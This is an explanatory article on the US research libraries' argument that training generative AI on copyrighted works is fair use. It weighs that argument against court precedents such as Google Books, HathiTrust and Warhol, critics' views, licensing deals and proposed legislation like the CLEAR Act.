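# The Association of Research Libraries' argument that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use

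## What does the Association of Research Libraries claim, and who speaks for it?

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) is a nonprofit whose members are large research libraries and archives in the United States and Canada, most of them at universities. Since 2023 it has argued that copying copyrighted works to train generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) is generally fair use under existing US law. Fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission and without payment. Many authors, artists, publishers and newspapers disagree, and some have sued the technology companies that do most of the copying.

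ARL usually speaks on copyright through the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), which it forms with the American Library Association (ALA), a broader body that also includes public and school libraries. LCA says the two associations represent more than 300,000 information professionals and thousands of libraries. This is a count of members, not a poll of librarians' views on AI.

A few people present most of the argument. Katherine Klosek, ARL's director of information policy and federal relations, writes and speaks for ARL on the subject, often with Marjory Blumenthal, a senior policy fellow at ALA. Jonathan Band, a copyright attorney, is counsel to LCA and supplies much of the legal reasoning. His remarks in interviews and webinars are one lawyer's opinion, but they are franker than LCA's short published texts and help explain them.

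### Fair use and the copies that training makes

Judges were applying fair use by 1841, as the Association of Research Libraries notes in *Celebrating 50+ Years of Fair Use* (2026), and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976. Section 107 of the Act gives courts four factors to weigh. The first is the purpose and character of the use. A nonprofit or educational purpose helps the copier, and a commercial one hurts. A transformative use, meaning one with a further purpose or a different character from the original, helps a lot. The second factor is the nature of the work, since a novel enjoys stronger protection than a table of prices. The third is the amount taken, measured by both its length and its importance to the whole. The fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original, or on its value. Courts have no formula for combining the factors, and the answer depends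 on the facts of each case, so a lawyer can rarely promise that a whole category of copying is lawful.

Developers copy entire works to train AI, so the amount taken seems to weigh against fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) is the government's official study of the question. *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Office generally counted copying entire works against fair use but thought it could be reasonable where a transformative purpose requires it.

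To build a language model, a developer first collects text from web pages, books bought and scanned, and in several cases books from pirate sites. This makes one set of copies. The developer makes more by cleaning the text and cutting it into tokens, short strings of characters that a computer handles as numbers. During training, a program takes a stretch of tokens, has the model predict the next one, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) to make the right token more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection, and the developer ends up with a very large file of numbers. At a July 2025 webinar of the Association of Research Libraries (2025), Yuanxiao Xu, a staff attorney at the nonprofit Authors Alliance, said that unlike a searchable database, the model works from statistical patterns, "not stored passages". This slightly overstates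 the difference, because OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges that its models sometimes memorise text, more often when the same text appears many times in the training data. LCA calls the whole input side "ingestion".

### The principles of 2023

Band spoke on the subject before LCA had published a position. In February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Ruttenberg (2023) interviewed him for ARL in *Generative AI and Copyright* about fair use and AI, and about whether an AI can be an author under copyright law. The interview was for Fair Use Week, an annual campaign that ARL coordinates. LCA then took part in a Copyright Office listening session on AI and literary works. In the Library Copyright Alliance's *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*, a post of 7 July, Klosek wrote that LCA had condensed its points from that session into a page of principles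 and sent them to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 5 July 2023. The document is dated 10 July.

ARL has stood by three claims that the Library Copyright Alliance made in 2023. The Alliance wrote that, based on well-established precedent, ingesting copyrighted works to create large language models "generally is a fair use" (Library Copyright Alliance, 2023). It sided with copyright owners on output, saying that a model's output infringes a work the model ingested if the two are substantially similar in protected expression. It also told Congress not to change the Copyright Act, saying the Act is "fully capable at this time" of dealing with AI, which leaves open whether it will need changing later.

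If an output infringes, LCA wrote, an owner who registered the original before the infringement can seek statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of actual loss. The owner can seek them from both the AI provider and the user whose prompt produced the copy. But the rule on output covers only "protected expression." Copyright protects an author's way of putting things but not facts, a point Klosek's post based on a Supreme Court case about telephone directories. On that reading, a model that restates the facts of a news story in fresh wording does not infringe.

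So LCA can defend training while conceding that some output is unlawful. A company could train a model lawfully and still owe damages for a passage the model produces. Band made the same distinction in EDUCAUSE's 2024 video *AI and Copyright*, which treats training, infringing output and copyright in AI-made work as separate issues.

Rights holders object to separating input from output. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which speaks for them, also uses the word "ingestion", but it argues that generative systems take in creative works to manufacture new material, whereas older, analytical AI only detects patterns or classifies data. If that is right, a court must consider the purpose of the copying to judge it, and that distinction matters much less. Charlesworth (2025) adds that models are prone to generate infringing copies of the works they trained on. Another concern is retrieval-augmented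 generation, in which, Charlesworth notes, a system finds and copies online material to answer a user's question. That copying happens after training and before any output, and the 2023 principles do not account for it.

LCA already addresses Charlesworth's first point in its text, saying that copyright owners can sue over output that copies protected expression. This is a good answer when the owner can find the copied passage, but a weaker one when the copy appears in a private chatbot conversation that no owner will see.

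One of LCA's two supporting arguments for its claim about training concerns payment. LCA argued that a language model takes in tens or hundreds of millions of works, so any single work's contribution is de minimis (too small to matter legally) and paying for ingestion is "neither appropriate nor feasible". That reasoning is fair for one novel among millions, but the works are valuable together, since there would be no model without them. Payment is also feasible for large owners of training material. In January 2024 OpenAI listed partnerships with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and said that one aim of its work with news organisations was to train on archives that are not publicly available. Such deals buy access as well as permission, so they do not prove that a developer owes anything for text on the open web. LCA's doubt about feasibility is more convincing for millions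 of scattered authors whom nobody could easily trace.

The other supporting argument was that owners can keep their works out of training by technical means such as the Robots Exclusion Protocol, in which a website owner posts a file asking bots to stay away. This point has aged worst of everything in the 2023 document. Compliance is voluntary, and the Association of Research Libraries reported in *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026) that bots harvesting library collections had ignored such files and disguised their addresses. Authors also can't put the file on a pirate site that hosts their books.

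LCA also wrote that AI may disrupt many professions besides the creative ones, and that the remedy should be an economy-wide policy rather than copyright, such as retraining through community colleges and public libraries.

### What "generally" leaves open

The principles list no exceptions. Read plainly, "generally" means that training is usually lawful, but that a court could still rule against a developer on the facts of a particular case. The most specific comments on which facts might matter came from Band at the Association of Research Libraries webinar, held a month after two federal judges in California issued the first rulings on training large language models. Band counted more than 40 pending cases and expected the litigation to last for years.

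Both rulings concerned commercial firms, Anthropic and Meta, and Band thought the analysis "likely would be very different" for, say, a scientist at a university. Band called it very risky for companies, and for academics in joint ventures with them, to train on shadow libraries, the pirate collections from which several developers took books. Band saw less danger for a purely academic researcher who could not afford to buy or license the books. This prediction is untested, since neither ruling had an academic defendant.

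Some rights holders argue that training harms authors even when no output copies them, because lawful AI-written books flood the market for their kind of work. This theory is usually called market dilution. Band rejects it, arguing that copyright exists partly to promote competition from works that are not substantially similar, and that harm to unknown future authors is speculative and nearly impossible to prove. But the two judges had split on the theory, and Band expected to hear much more of it. Of the open points, this is the most dangerous to LCA's claim. An exception for pirated books would leave most of the rule intact, but one for models whose output competes with human authors could cover nearly every commercial chatbot. The claim that training is "generally" fair use would then apply to little more than university research.

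ARL's own staff have sometimes dropped the qualifier. In the July 2023 post on the Library Copyright Alliance site, Klosek called ingestion "an established fair use", citing the appeals court rulings in favour of Google Books and the HathiTrust digital library. Those rulings were about scanning and searching books. No court had yet ruled on training a large language model, so the claim relied on the argument that training resembles scanning and searching.

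### OpenAI cites the libraries

On 30 October 2023 the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) responded to the Copyright Office's formal inquiry into AI. In *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023), LCA repeated that new legislation is unnecessary, said generative AI could democratise teaching, learning and research, and discussed consent, licensing and voluntary measures for training material.

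Ten weeks later, OpenAI referred to the comments in a dispute with The New York Times. The newspaper had sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. In a blog post on 8 January 2024, OpenAI wrote that training on "publicly available internet materials is fair use" and listed "library associations", along with academics, startups and leading US companies, among those who had told the Copyright Office as much. OpenAI's claim is stronger than LCA's because it omits "generally", but narrower because it covers only public internet material. LCA had written of copyrighted works without saying where a developer finds them.

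On 23 January, Klosek and Blumenthal (2024) confirmed the position for which OpenAI had cited library associations, in *Training Generative AI Models on Copyrighted Works Is Fair Use*. They explained that LCA had drafted its principles because some people wanted Congress to change copyright law so that AI developers would have to license the works they train on. They feared that such schemes could stunt the technology and make it less useful to researchers and students, among others. They also stressed the "careful and critical distinction" between input and output, which OpenAI's mention of "library associations" did not convey. They added that LCA was not involved in any of the AI lawsuits, but the filings listed beside the Library Copyright Alliance's *Pro Codes Testimony* (2026) now include amicus briefs, which outsiders file to inform or persuade a court, in two AI cases during August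 and September 2025.

### The restatement of 2025

In October 2025, the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) issued a new *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A November briefing by Klosek and Blumenthal, *Revisiting the Library Copyright Alliance Principles on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), was advertised as covering the "most recent iteration" of the principles and legal questions that the courts had not settled. On 10 December, Blumenthal and Klosek's *Revisiting the Library Copyright Alliance Statement on AI and Copyright* (2025) introduced the statement to a wider readership, including people who had never heard of LCA, and linked it to access to copyrighted works for both scholarly and nonscholarly uses.

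LCA still considers existing copyright law adequate. The title changed from "principles" on AI to a "statement" on generative AI, the kind that nearly all the lawsuits concern. The wording on training may also have become firmer. The Association of Research Libraries' April 2026 summary of the statement omits "generally" from the claim that training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. This is weak evidence of a change, because Klosek's July 2023 post and the title of the January 2024 post also omitted the word, while the principles themselves included it.

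The 2023 principles do not distinguish between universities and companies. In May 2026, however, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) described itself in *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* as defending fair use for AI training "particularly in nonprofit educational and research contexts". ARL has not said that commercial training falls outside fair use, but it now emphasizes the users for whom Band thinks the case is easiest.

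Federal officials have also taken positions similar to LCA's on whether Congress should act. At the hearing ARL reported on, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators that amending section 107 for AI training seemed potentially premature. Two months earlier, the White House had published an AI policy framework that "aligns with" LCA's position, as Klosek and McColgan noted in ARL's March briefing. In it, the administration said it believes training does not violate copyright law, acknowledged that others disagree, and asked Congress to let the courts decide.

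## Do the Google Books and HathiTrust rulings cover generative AI?

Leaving fair use to the courts suits the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), which thinks they have already mostly settled the matter. The "well-established precedent" it invoked in 2023 is chiefly two decisions of the federal appeals court in New York, in favour of Google Books and of HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities. Klosek still based the libraries' position on the two cases in May 2026, in Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook*. The trial judge hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI must follow both decisions wherever they apply, but neither case involved AI that generates text.

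### What the courts allowed

Starting in 2004, several research universities let Google scan the books in their collections, and in 2008 thirteen universities announced a shared repository for the scans. Authors and authors' groups sued over the copying. By the time the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* in 2014, the repository held more than ten million works. Anyone could search it for a word. Unless the copyright owner had agreed to more, the results for a book in copyright listed the pages where the word appeared and how often it appeared on each, but showed no text from the book.

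The court called a searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use". The search results were lists of page numbers, which serve a different purpose from the text of a book, and the court saw no evidence that authors write books so that people can search them. The collection included every type of work, but a book's creative nature matters less when the copier has a transformative purpose. HathiTrust had copied whole books because full-text search requires it. The court counted only the market harm that occurs when a copy substitutes for the original, and a list of page numbers does not substitute for a book.

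Two other parts of the ruling are relevant to AI. The trial judge had praised HathiTrust's "invaluable" contribution to knowledge, but the appeals court said that a copy must serve a new function to be transformative, however useful it is. A developer therefore can't win on the first factor just by showing that chatbots are useful. HathiTrust also gave the full text to people whose disabilities kept them from reading print. The court found that this use wasn't transformative, because those patrons read the books for the same purpose as anyone else, but that it was still fair.

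Google's case was harder, since Google is a business and did show text. Leval (2015), in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.*, described a collection of more than 20 million scanned books and a search page with strict limits. A search displayed at most three "snippets" from a book, each normally an eighth of a page, and repeating the search brought up the same three. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wants. Researchers for the plaintiffs spent weeks trying to extract the plaintiffs' books. They never got as much as 16% of any one book, and what they did get was mostly scattered pieces.

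Judge Leval found Google's purpose highly transformative because book search supplies information about books. Snippets make that information more useful. A searcher who finds 39 mentions of Einstein in a book can see whether they refer to the physicist or the author's cat. Google's profit motive did not outweigh that purpose. The plaintiffs' books were factual, but Leval wrote that fiction would not have changed his analysis of the second factor. On the third factor, how much Google copied mattered less than how much it let the public see. Leval accepted that snippets would lose authors some sales, such as when a student only needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. But copyright doesn't protect that fact, and the losses were too small to turn the fourth factor against Google.

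Leval hedged these conclusions. He opened the opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and he approved snippets only as Google then displayed them. He wrote that it would be "a very different question" if a searcher could get 16% of a book in one coherent block.

An earlier ruling from another appeals court is in some ways closer to AI training. Traxler (2009), in *A. V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, upheld the archive behind Turnitin, a commercial service that checks student papers for plagiarism. Turnitin stored each paper whole and compared later papers against it. Four high school students sued over papers that included fiction and poetry. Judge Traxler held that a use can be transformative without changing the original if its purpose is different. The company's employees did not read the archived papers, and its use of them was "completely unrelated to expressive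 content".

### From searching books to training on them

Google and the libraries copied millions of whole books without permission. The courts allowed this because the copying extracted information about the books and gave readers no substitute for them. LCA argues that training a model is similar because the developer also copies whole works to extract information (roughly, which words tend to follow which) and doesn't give the copies to readers. It concludes that if copying for search is fair use, copying for training should be too.

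Klosek put this more briefly in the Library Copyright Alliance's July 2023 post, saying the appeals court had approved mass copying for "non-expressive uses of those works, such as text and data mining". In a non-expressive use, a machine copies a work to extract information about it, without conveying the author's writing to anyone. The term comes from legal scholars, including Matthew Sag of Emory University, not from the two opinions. In the HathiTrust appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit listed Band as counsel for ALA and Sag as counsel for a group of digital humanities and law scholars.

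Klosek's summary slightly overstates the holdings. The HathiTrust court ruled on search and on access for disabled readers. Leval discussed text mining with approval, in particular Google's ngrams tool, which charts how often people have used a word or phrase over the centuries, but he treated it as one part of a larger search service. Ngrams is still the most helpful thing in either opinion for LCA, because a chart of word use is a statistic drawn from the whole collection rather than information about any particular book. A model's parameters are also statistics, though far more elaborate ones.

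### One novel, copied twice

Suppose a crime novel published in 2012 is still in copyright. For book search, Google scans all 300 pages, turns the images into text and records where each word occurs. Somebody interested in poisons searches for "arsenic" and learns that the word appears on 14 pages, with three snippets showing how the author uses it. The searcher can't follow the plot from the snippets and has to buy or borrow the book to read it.

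To train a model, a developer copies the same 300 pages. A program compares each word the model predicts with the word the author chose, and adjusts the model accordingly. Later, a user asks for a crime story set in a lighthouse, and the model writes a new one.

The analogy holds for most of this process. In both cases a machine takes in the whole book and no person reads the copy. Under Leval's reasoning, it matters little that the book is fiction. If the lighthouse story repeats nothing the author wrote, its reader has seen less of the novel than the person who saw three snippets.

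The analogy is weakest on word order. If Google shuffled the words on every page of the novel, a HathiTrust-style search for "arsenic" would return the same results, because the search depends only on which words are on which page. Training on the shuffled novel would be nearly worthless, because a model learns to write from the order of the words. An author's choice and arrangement of words is much of what copyright protects in prose. Leval made the related point that even all the words of a book would hardly substitute for it if they were in alphabetical order.

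A search result is also about the novel, while the lighthouse story is not. Google justified copying the novel by arguing that nobody could search it otherwise. But a developer could leave this one book out of millions and the model would be practically the same. LCA weakened its own position on this point in 2023 by arguing that any single work contributes almost nothing to a model. Its best answer is again the ngrams tool, which Leval counted in Google's favour even though a chart covering two centuries of English would also look no different without the novel.

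Another risk is that a model will reveal the text it was trained on. Google stored its scans on computers closed to the public and limited in advance how much of them anyone could see. A developer gives the public access to the model itself, and some models can reproduce parts of works they trained on. If an ordinary user could get a whole chapter of the novel from the model, that chapter would be a coherent block of text, which Leval's ruling did not cover.

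### Does training exploit the author's expression?

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in detail against the analogy in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, sorting the older cases by the purpose of the copying. Google wanted to help people find books, and Turnitin wanted to catch plagiarists. In another line of cases, software companies copied a rival's code to learn how to make their own products work with its games or consoles. None of them was trying to profit from how well the copied material was written. Charlesworth argues that AI developers copy novels, songs and pictures for their creative expression and use the results to produce more such works.

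Part of Charlesworth's argument is that a model stores the works it trains on. To counter the claim that training only extracts information, Charlesworth imagines a table that gives the first word of *Pride and Prejudice*, then the second, and so on to the end. The table contains only information about the novel, yet anyone could write out the novel from it. This is a good answer to the view that copyright disappears when prose becomes numbers. But the table keeps every word in its place, which a model often fails to do. One would have to test a given model to find out whether it has retained the crime novel, and the result may well differ between an obscure book and one widely quoted online.

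The argument about purpose is stronger, because it would hold even if the model retained nothing. Charlesworth quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who describes a non-expressive use as one that is "indifferent to the expressive choices made by the author" and says that training is far from indifferent to them. That is hard to dispute when the program scores every prediction against the author's next word. Charlesworth also cites the scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who generally defend machine learning on copyrighted works but thought that training a system to make songs in the style of Ariana Grande raised a "tougher" question.

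Sag (2026) doesn't think the developer's interest in good writing decides whether training is fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, written in October in support of neither side, he set out a rule for the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases. He draws it from the Google Books, HathiTrust, Turnitin and video game decisions. Copying that is purely technical and does not "communicate an author's original expression to a new audience" doesn't displace the original, and is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. Sag considers it too vague to say that models "absorb" expressive value, and thinks a court should look at what a model puts out under realistic conditions.

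Leval's opinion gives this approach good support. He considered how much the plaintiffs' researchers had extracted in weeks of work, and noted that a book costs little compared with the labour of collecting snippets. By the same reasoning, a passage that an expert extracts from a model with thousands of contrived prompts should count for less than one the model produces in reply to an ordinary request.

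Charlesworth objects that no court has adopted such a rule. In Sega v. Accolade, one of the video game cases, the appeals court said that copying during development can infringe even when the final product does not. But the court found the copying in that case fair, and Sag's rule makes an exception for market harm, so the decision is compatible with the rule. Charlesworth uses a 2018 case to mark the limit of Google Books, and that case also fits Sag's rule. The New York appeals court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded nearly all television broadcasts and let clients search the captions and play the clips. TVEyes relied on Google Books but lost because it gave clients virtually everything they wanted to see of Fox News's footage.

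LCA and Sag's argument depends on the premise that a developer makes no expressive use of a book unless some of the author's expression reaches a reader. Charlesworth thinks the use is expressive if the developer draws value from the expression. The older cases don't settle the dispute, because the courts never had to choose between these views. Google and Turnitin drew no value from how well anyone wrote and showed the public little or none of the writing, so they would have won under either view, while TVEyes would have lost under both. An AI developer profits from the quality of the writing but, if the model works as intended, shows none of it to anyone. LCA's position is a reasonable extension of the cases, but they do not establish it.

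### What Warhol changed

Less than two months before LCA published its principles, the Supreme Court narrowed the idea of transformative use. The case concerned a magazine's use of a silkscreen of the musician Prince, which Andy Warhol had made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. As Charlesworth recounts, the Court held that the magazine's use was not transformative because the silkscreen substituted for the photograph. The Court reasoned that if any new meaning or further purpose were enough, authors would lose their right to control adaptations of their work. When the original and the copy have much the same purpose and the use is commercial, the first fair use factor will probably favour the owner, unless the copier has some other justification.

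The Copyright Alliance argued in an October 2026 brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI that Warhol had significantly undermined the decisions AI companies rely on, that Google Books is distinguishable, and that old fair use cases do not dictate the outcome of new ones even when the technology is similar. Leval's hedges support that last point, as does the HathiTrust court's remark that a different record might justify a future claim.

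The Copyright Alliance is less convincing when it argues that Warhol weakened the older cases. In 2015 Leval had already warned against taking the word "transformative" too literally, and wrote that a copier "must have justification for the taking". Google Books would easily pass the Warhol test, because a search index has a very different purpose from a novel and can't replace one. Appeals courts also still use the older cases. In 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit quoted the HathiTrust definition of a transformative use in Richardson v. Townsquare Media, and the Tenth Circuit cited HathiTrust in a case against Netflix.

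Warhol is a bigger problem for extending the search rulings to training, because fair use now depends heavily on how a judge describes the purpose of the copying. Novelists share that purpose if it is to produce fiction for people to read, but not if it is to build a statistical model of language. Sag argues that a use as transformative as training makes the developer's commercial motive essentially irrelevant. This agrees with Leval but assumes the purpose is to build a model, since under Warhol a commercial motive counts heavily against a copier who shares the author's purpose. It helps Sag's argument that two California judges called training highly transformative in 2025, after Warhol, but their rulings do not bind the judge in New York.

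## Why do libraries defend training by AI companies?

Libraries defend commercial training mainly because they think a ruling against AI companies would also restrict researchers. Klosek and Blumenthal made this case in their January 2024 post. They feared a rule that would let scholars train AI only on works in the public domain, which copyright doesn't cover. They wrote that such works are "not representative of the full scope of culture". Under that rule, a scholar could train a model on Victorian novels but not on novels about the pandemic.

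They were drawing on *Licensing research content via agreements that authorize uses of artificial intelligence* (2024), by Samberg, Vollmer and Teremi, three staff members of the UC Berkeley Library. The paper had argued that training only on "safe" works would also bias research towards authors whose works happened to be available.

### Text and data mining

In text and data mining, researchers use software to find patterns in collections too large for anyone to read. Samberg and colleagues explain that a researcher can find the words twentieth-century novelists used for happiness without any AI, by searching a collection for "mirth" and other synonyms. To find happy characters, the researcher would probably have to train a model on examples of how such characters behave and run it on the whole collection. Scholars had trained models like this, which sort passages but don't generate text,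 for years without controversy. The University of California (2024) lists mining studies of gender in fiction, slave narratives, the effects of Hurricane Katrina on Black New Orleans and the spread of conspiracy theories.

Samberg and colleagues think the HathiTrust, Google Books and Turnitin rulings already protect this work. They also conclude that training AI is fair use in general, and "particularly so" in nonprofit research. Their claim about research is much easier to defend than their claim about training in general. The University of California calls research training transformative because the AI learns "for predictive and analytical purposes". That description fits a model that identifies happy characters much better than it fits a chatbot that invents them.

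Still, some research would be unprotected if a court allowed training only for models that don't generate anything. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes an MIT project that started from about 12,000 papers on making metal oxides. The researchers trained a neural network to extract the conditions for making each material, then used the results to train a second model that generates recipes for new materials. The second model is generative, but its recipes are facts or methods, which copyright doesn't protect. A court could avoid restricting this project by prohibiting output that copies authors' expression instead of prohibiting generative training.

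Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt and a supporter of the libraries, wrote in September 2026 that a ruling against OpenAI would endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and, "most importantly", text and data mining for research.

### Licences that forbid AI

Publishers already restrict computational research by contract. In the United States, a publisher can require a library to give up fair use rights to get a licence. The University of California's libraries spend more than $60 million a year on shared licences for electronic content, and vendors may ask tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars more for the right to mine it. Samberg and colleagues warn that a clause preserving fair use may not help if a later clause restricts AI, because the more specific clause prevails.

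*AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails* (Klosek and Teremi, 2025) describes a publisher that banned AI use of some of the material it licensed to UC Berkeley. The publisher said AI rights would cost significantly more, but couldn't give a price or any terms. It also said no other client had asked for such rights, although other libraries told Berkeley they had. Some publishers have added bans after a library had signed (Klosek and McColgan, 2025, *ARL Public Policy Briefing*).

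Penguin Random House now prints a notice in its books forbidding their use for AI training, but Klosek and Teremi point out that a notice can't override fair use. It's less clear whether website terms can, since courts often treat a click as agreement. In 2024 a federal court in California found that X's contractual ban on scraping interfered with fair use, and Klosek and Teremi hope other courts will follow that ruling.

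These disputes show that publishers will charge for research uses when they can, but not that libraries need OpenAI to win its case. Even if OpenAI won, a publisher could still write an AI ban into a library's licence. Samberg and colleagues admit this, and say "the real work" is to get laws that stop contracts from overriding fair use in nonprofit research and teaching. More than forty countries, including all those in the European Union, already limit contracts this way. But a loss for OpenAI could make things worse for libraries. If training needed permission, a publisher could demand payment for training even on printed books that a library had bought and scanned, which no licence covers.

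In comments to the White House, which Knowledgespeak summarised, LCA said the administration should seek legislation if courts let licences override fair use, and should ask Congress to act if judges restricted generative AI. LCA's advice to leave the Copyright Act alone therefore depends on courts continuing to read fair use broadly.

### Digital locks

Encryption on ebooks and films also hinders researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking these digital locks, even for a lawful use. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, usually on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption lets researchers affiliated with a university break the locks on books and films to build collections for text and data mining. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024) treats the affiliation requirement as a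 flaw.

Authors Alliance and LCA petitioned to renew the exemption in the current round. On 30 October 2026, ARL reported that the Register "intends to recommend" renewal, but the Librarian makes the decision. The Copyright Office reached the same stage in the previous round, when nobody opposed renewing the part that covers literary works, according to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Recommends Renewal of the Existing Text Data Mining Exemptions* (2023).

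Congress allows these exemptions only for uses that don't infringe copyright. If courts held that training infringes no matter who does it, researchers who train models could lose the legal basis for their exemption. But the exemption is also an example of a rule that protects university research without helping AI companies.

### The CLEAR Act

In February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act). The bill would require anyone who trains or releases a generative AI model to send the Copyright Office a summary of each copyrighted work in the training data. The summary would be due 30 days before the model's first commercial use or release. Copyright owners could sue a developer that didn't file, and a court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year. The court could also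 order the developer to stop using the work until it filed.

Klosek and McColgan (2026), in *Public Policy Briefing*, objected that the bill would almost certainly cover libraries that train and release models for research. They said the bill has no exception for research or education, and that library collections are too large for the reporting to be workable.

The bill's text largely supports Klosek and McColgan. It applies to any "person" and covers noncommercial and private releases, so a librarian who sent a model to a colleague at another university might have to file. But the duty is narrower than their phrase "all copyrighted works" suggests. It covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings, and it applies only to models designed to produce expressive material such as text or images, which would leave out the model that finds happy characters.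 Limiting the duty to registered works helps libraries less than it might seem because, as Klosek and McColgan note, a library may not know whether an item in its archives was ever registered.

Libraries are less convincing when they say that the bill would be unworkable even if it exempted them. If Congress exempted all nonprofit research, libraries would not have to report anything for that research. The bill's supporters might accept such an exemption, because their complaint is about businesses. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *What They're Saying* (2026) describes a duty on "companies", and the Copyright Alliance (2026) refers to businesses that offer generative AI to the public.

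Re:Create, a coalition that includes ARL, went further and argued that the bill would erase the fair use right. The bill's text does not do that, and a developer that filed its notice could still rely on fair use. Klosek and McColgan thought the bill unlikely to become law in the current Congress, but the demand for disclosure may last longer. According to ARL, Perlmutter told senators in May that letting owners know when developers train on their works is a "critically important goal".

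### Could the law protect research and charge companies?

Researchers may not need AI companies to win their cases, because a court could rule against OpenAI without restricting university research. Klosek herself wrote in Techdirt that a court would probably side with AI uses in education and research. Band also thinks universities have an easier case than the companies, and the Copyright Office has said noncommercial research is likely to be fair use.

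The risk to universities from a ruling against an AI company would depend largely on why the company lost. If a judge found that the company's chatbot took sales from the books it had trained on, the ruling would pose little risk to a university that trained a model to sort passages. If the judge instead accepted Charlesworth's argument that training exploits authors' expression whatever the model later produces, publishers could use the same argument against a university training a language model. The university could still cite its nonprofit purpose, but it would have lost its best argument that the training was transformative.

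Legislators can separate universities from companies more cleanly, and in Europe they have. Article 3 of the EU's copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and publishers can't use contracts to prevent it. Article 4 covers other mining, including by companies, but lets copyright owners opt out. Samberg and colleagues at Berkeley, on whom Klosek and Blumenthal relied, suggest that US agencies could consider something similar, and say that "a different legislative and regulatory approach may be appropriate in the commercial context".

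The European distinction between research and commercial use also has problems. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, argues that uncertainty about the two articles harms public-interest research and AI development. Creative Commons wants a wider research exception that would allow partnerships with companies and let scholars share their datasets so others can check the results. Research is also hard to separate from commerce in practice. Schneider and colleagues note that most academic research starts as a noncommercial project but may later lead to a product, and they doubt that courts will draw a clear line soon. These problems are good reasons for a broad research exception but weaker reasons to let every company train for free.

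Brandon Butler, the executive director of Re:Create, gives a more strategic reason for not dividing the users of fair use. In remarks that the Association of Research Libraries published in 2026, he called fair use "a single, unified right" whose users are all stronger when they stand together. This makes political sense, because researchers have less influence alone than when allied with journalists, filmmakers and technology firms. But it settles little about the law, since courts apply the same four factors to everyone and often reach different answers.

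### Should AI companies buy licences?

Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, argues in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026) that licensing supports AI innovation. The Copyright Alliance (2023) had already told the Copyright Office that some successful developers don't scrape the internet indiscriminately, so developers can't claim they need to. The licensing market has grown since then. Schneider and colleagues list deals between OpenAI and Hearst and between Microsoft and HarperCollins. HarperCollins includes a book only if its author agrees, and pays roughly a few thousand dollars for it.

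Most academic authors would get much less. Cambridge University Press offers its book authors a 20% royalty on AI licensing. Schneider and colleagues estimate that if the press licensed about 141,000 titles for $5 million, authors would receive about $7 a book. The royalty offer generally excludes journal article authors.

Sag goes further than LCA, which in 2023 called paying for training unfeasible. In his post *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he calls clearing the rights to the open internet "literally impossible", because finding an owner and negotiating a price would usually cost more than the permission is worth. Supporters of licensing at this scale often cite ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, but Sag answers that paying a few million people is very different from paying hundreds of millions or billions. However, a court could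 find market harm only where a working licensing market exists, so a developer might have to pay The New York Times without having to trace every blogger.

Sag also replies that owners have no right to charge for transformative uses. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, hardly any use would qualify as fair, because the copier never pays. This argument protects a developer only if training is transformative, which the two sides dispute. Sag also accepts that using the extracted information to build a direct substitute for a particular source could count against a developer in court.

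The argument about lost fees is the best reason for libraries to care how the AI companies' cases come out. Publishers already sell mining rights, so if a court counted lost training fees as market harm, a publisher could use its own price list as evidence against a university that mined without paying. A judge could still favour the university because its work is nonprofit, but the publisher would have a stronger argument on market harm, the fourth fair use factor.

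### Unease on campus and allies in industry

Some people at universities want payment, or at least control over who trains on their work. MIT Press and other publishers within MIT may want licensing income, Schneider and colleagues report, and thesis authors have asked the MIT Libraries about companies training on their work without consent or compensation. The libraries themselves want their researchers to have full fair use rights, but they also hold large collections, and licensing these for AI could help pay for storing them and making them available.

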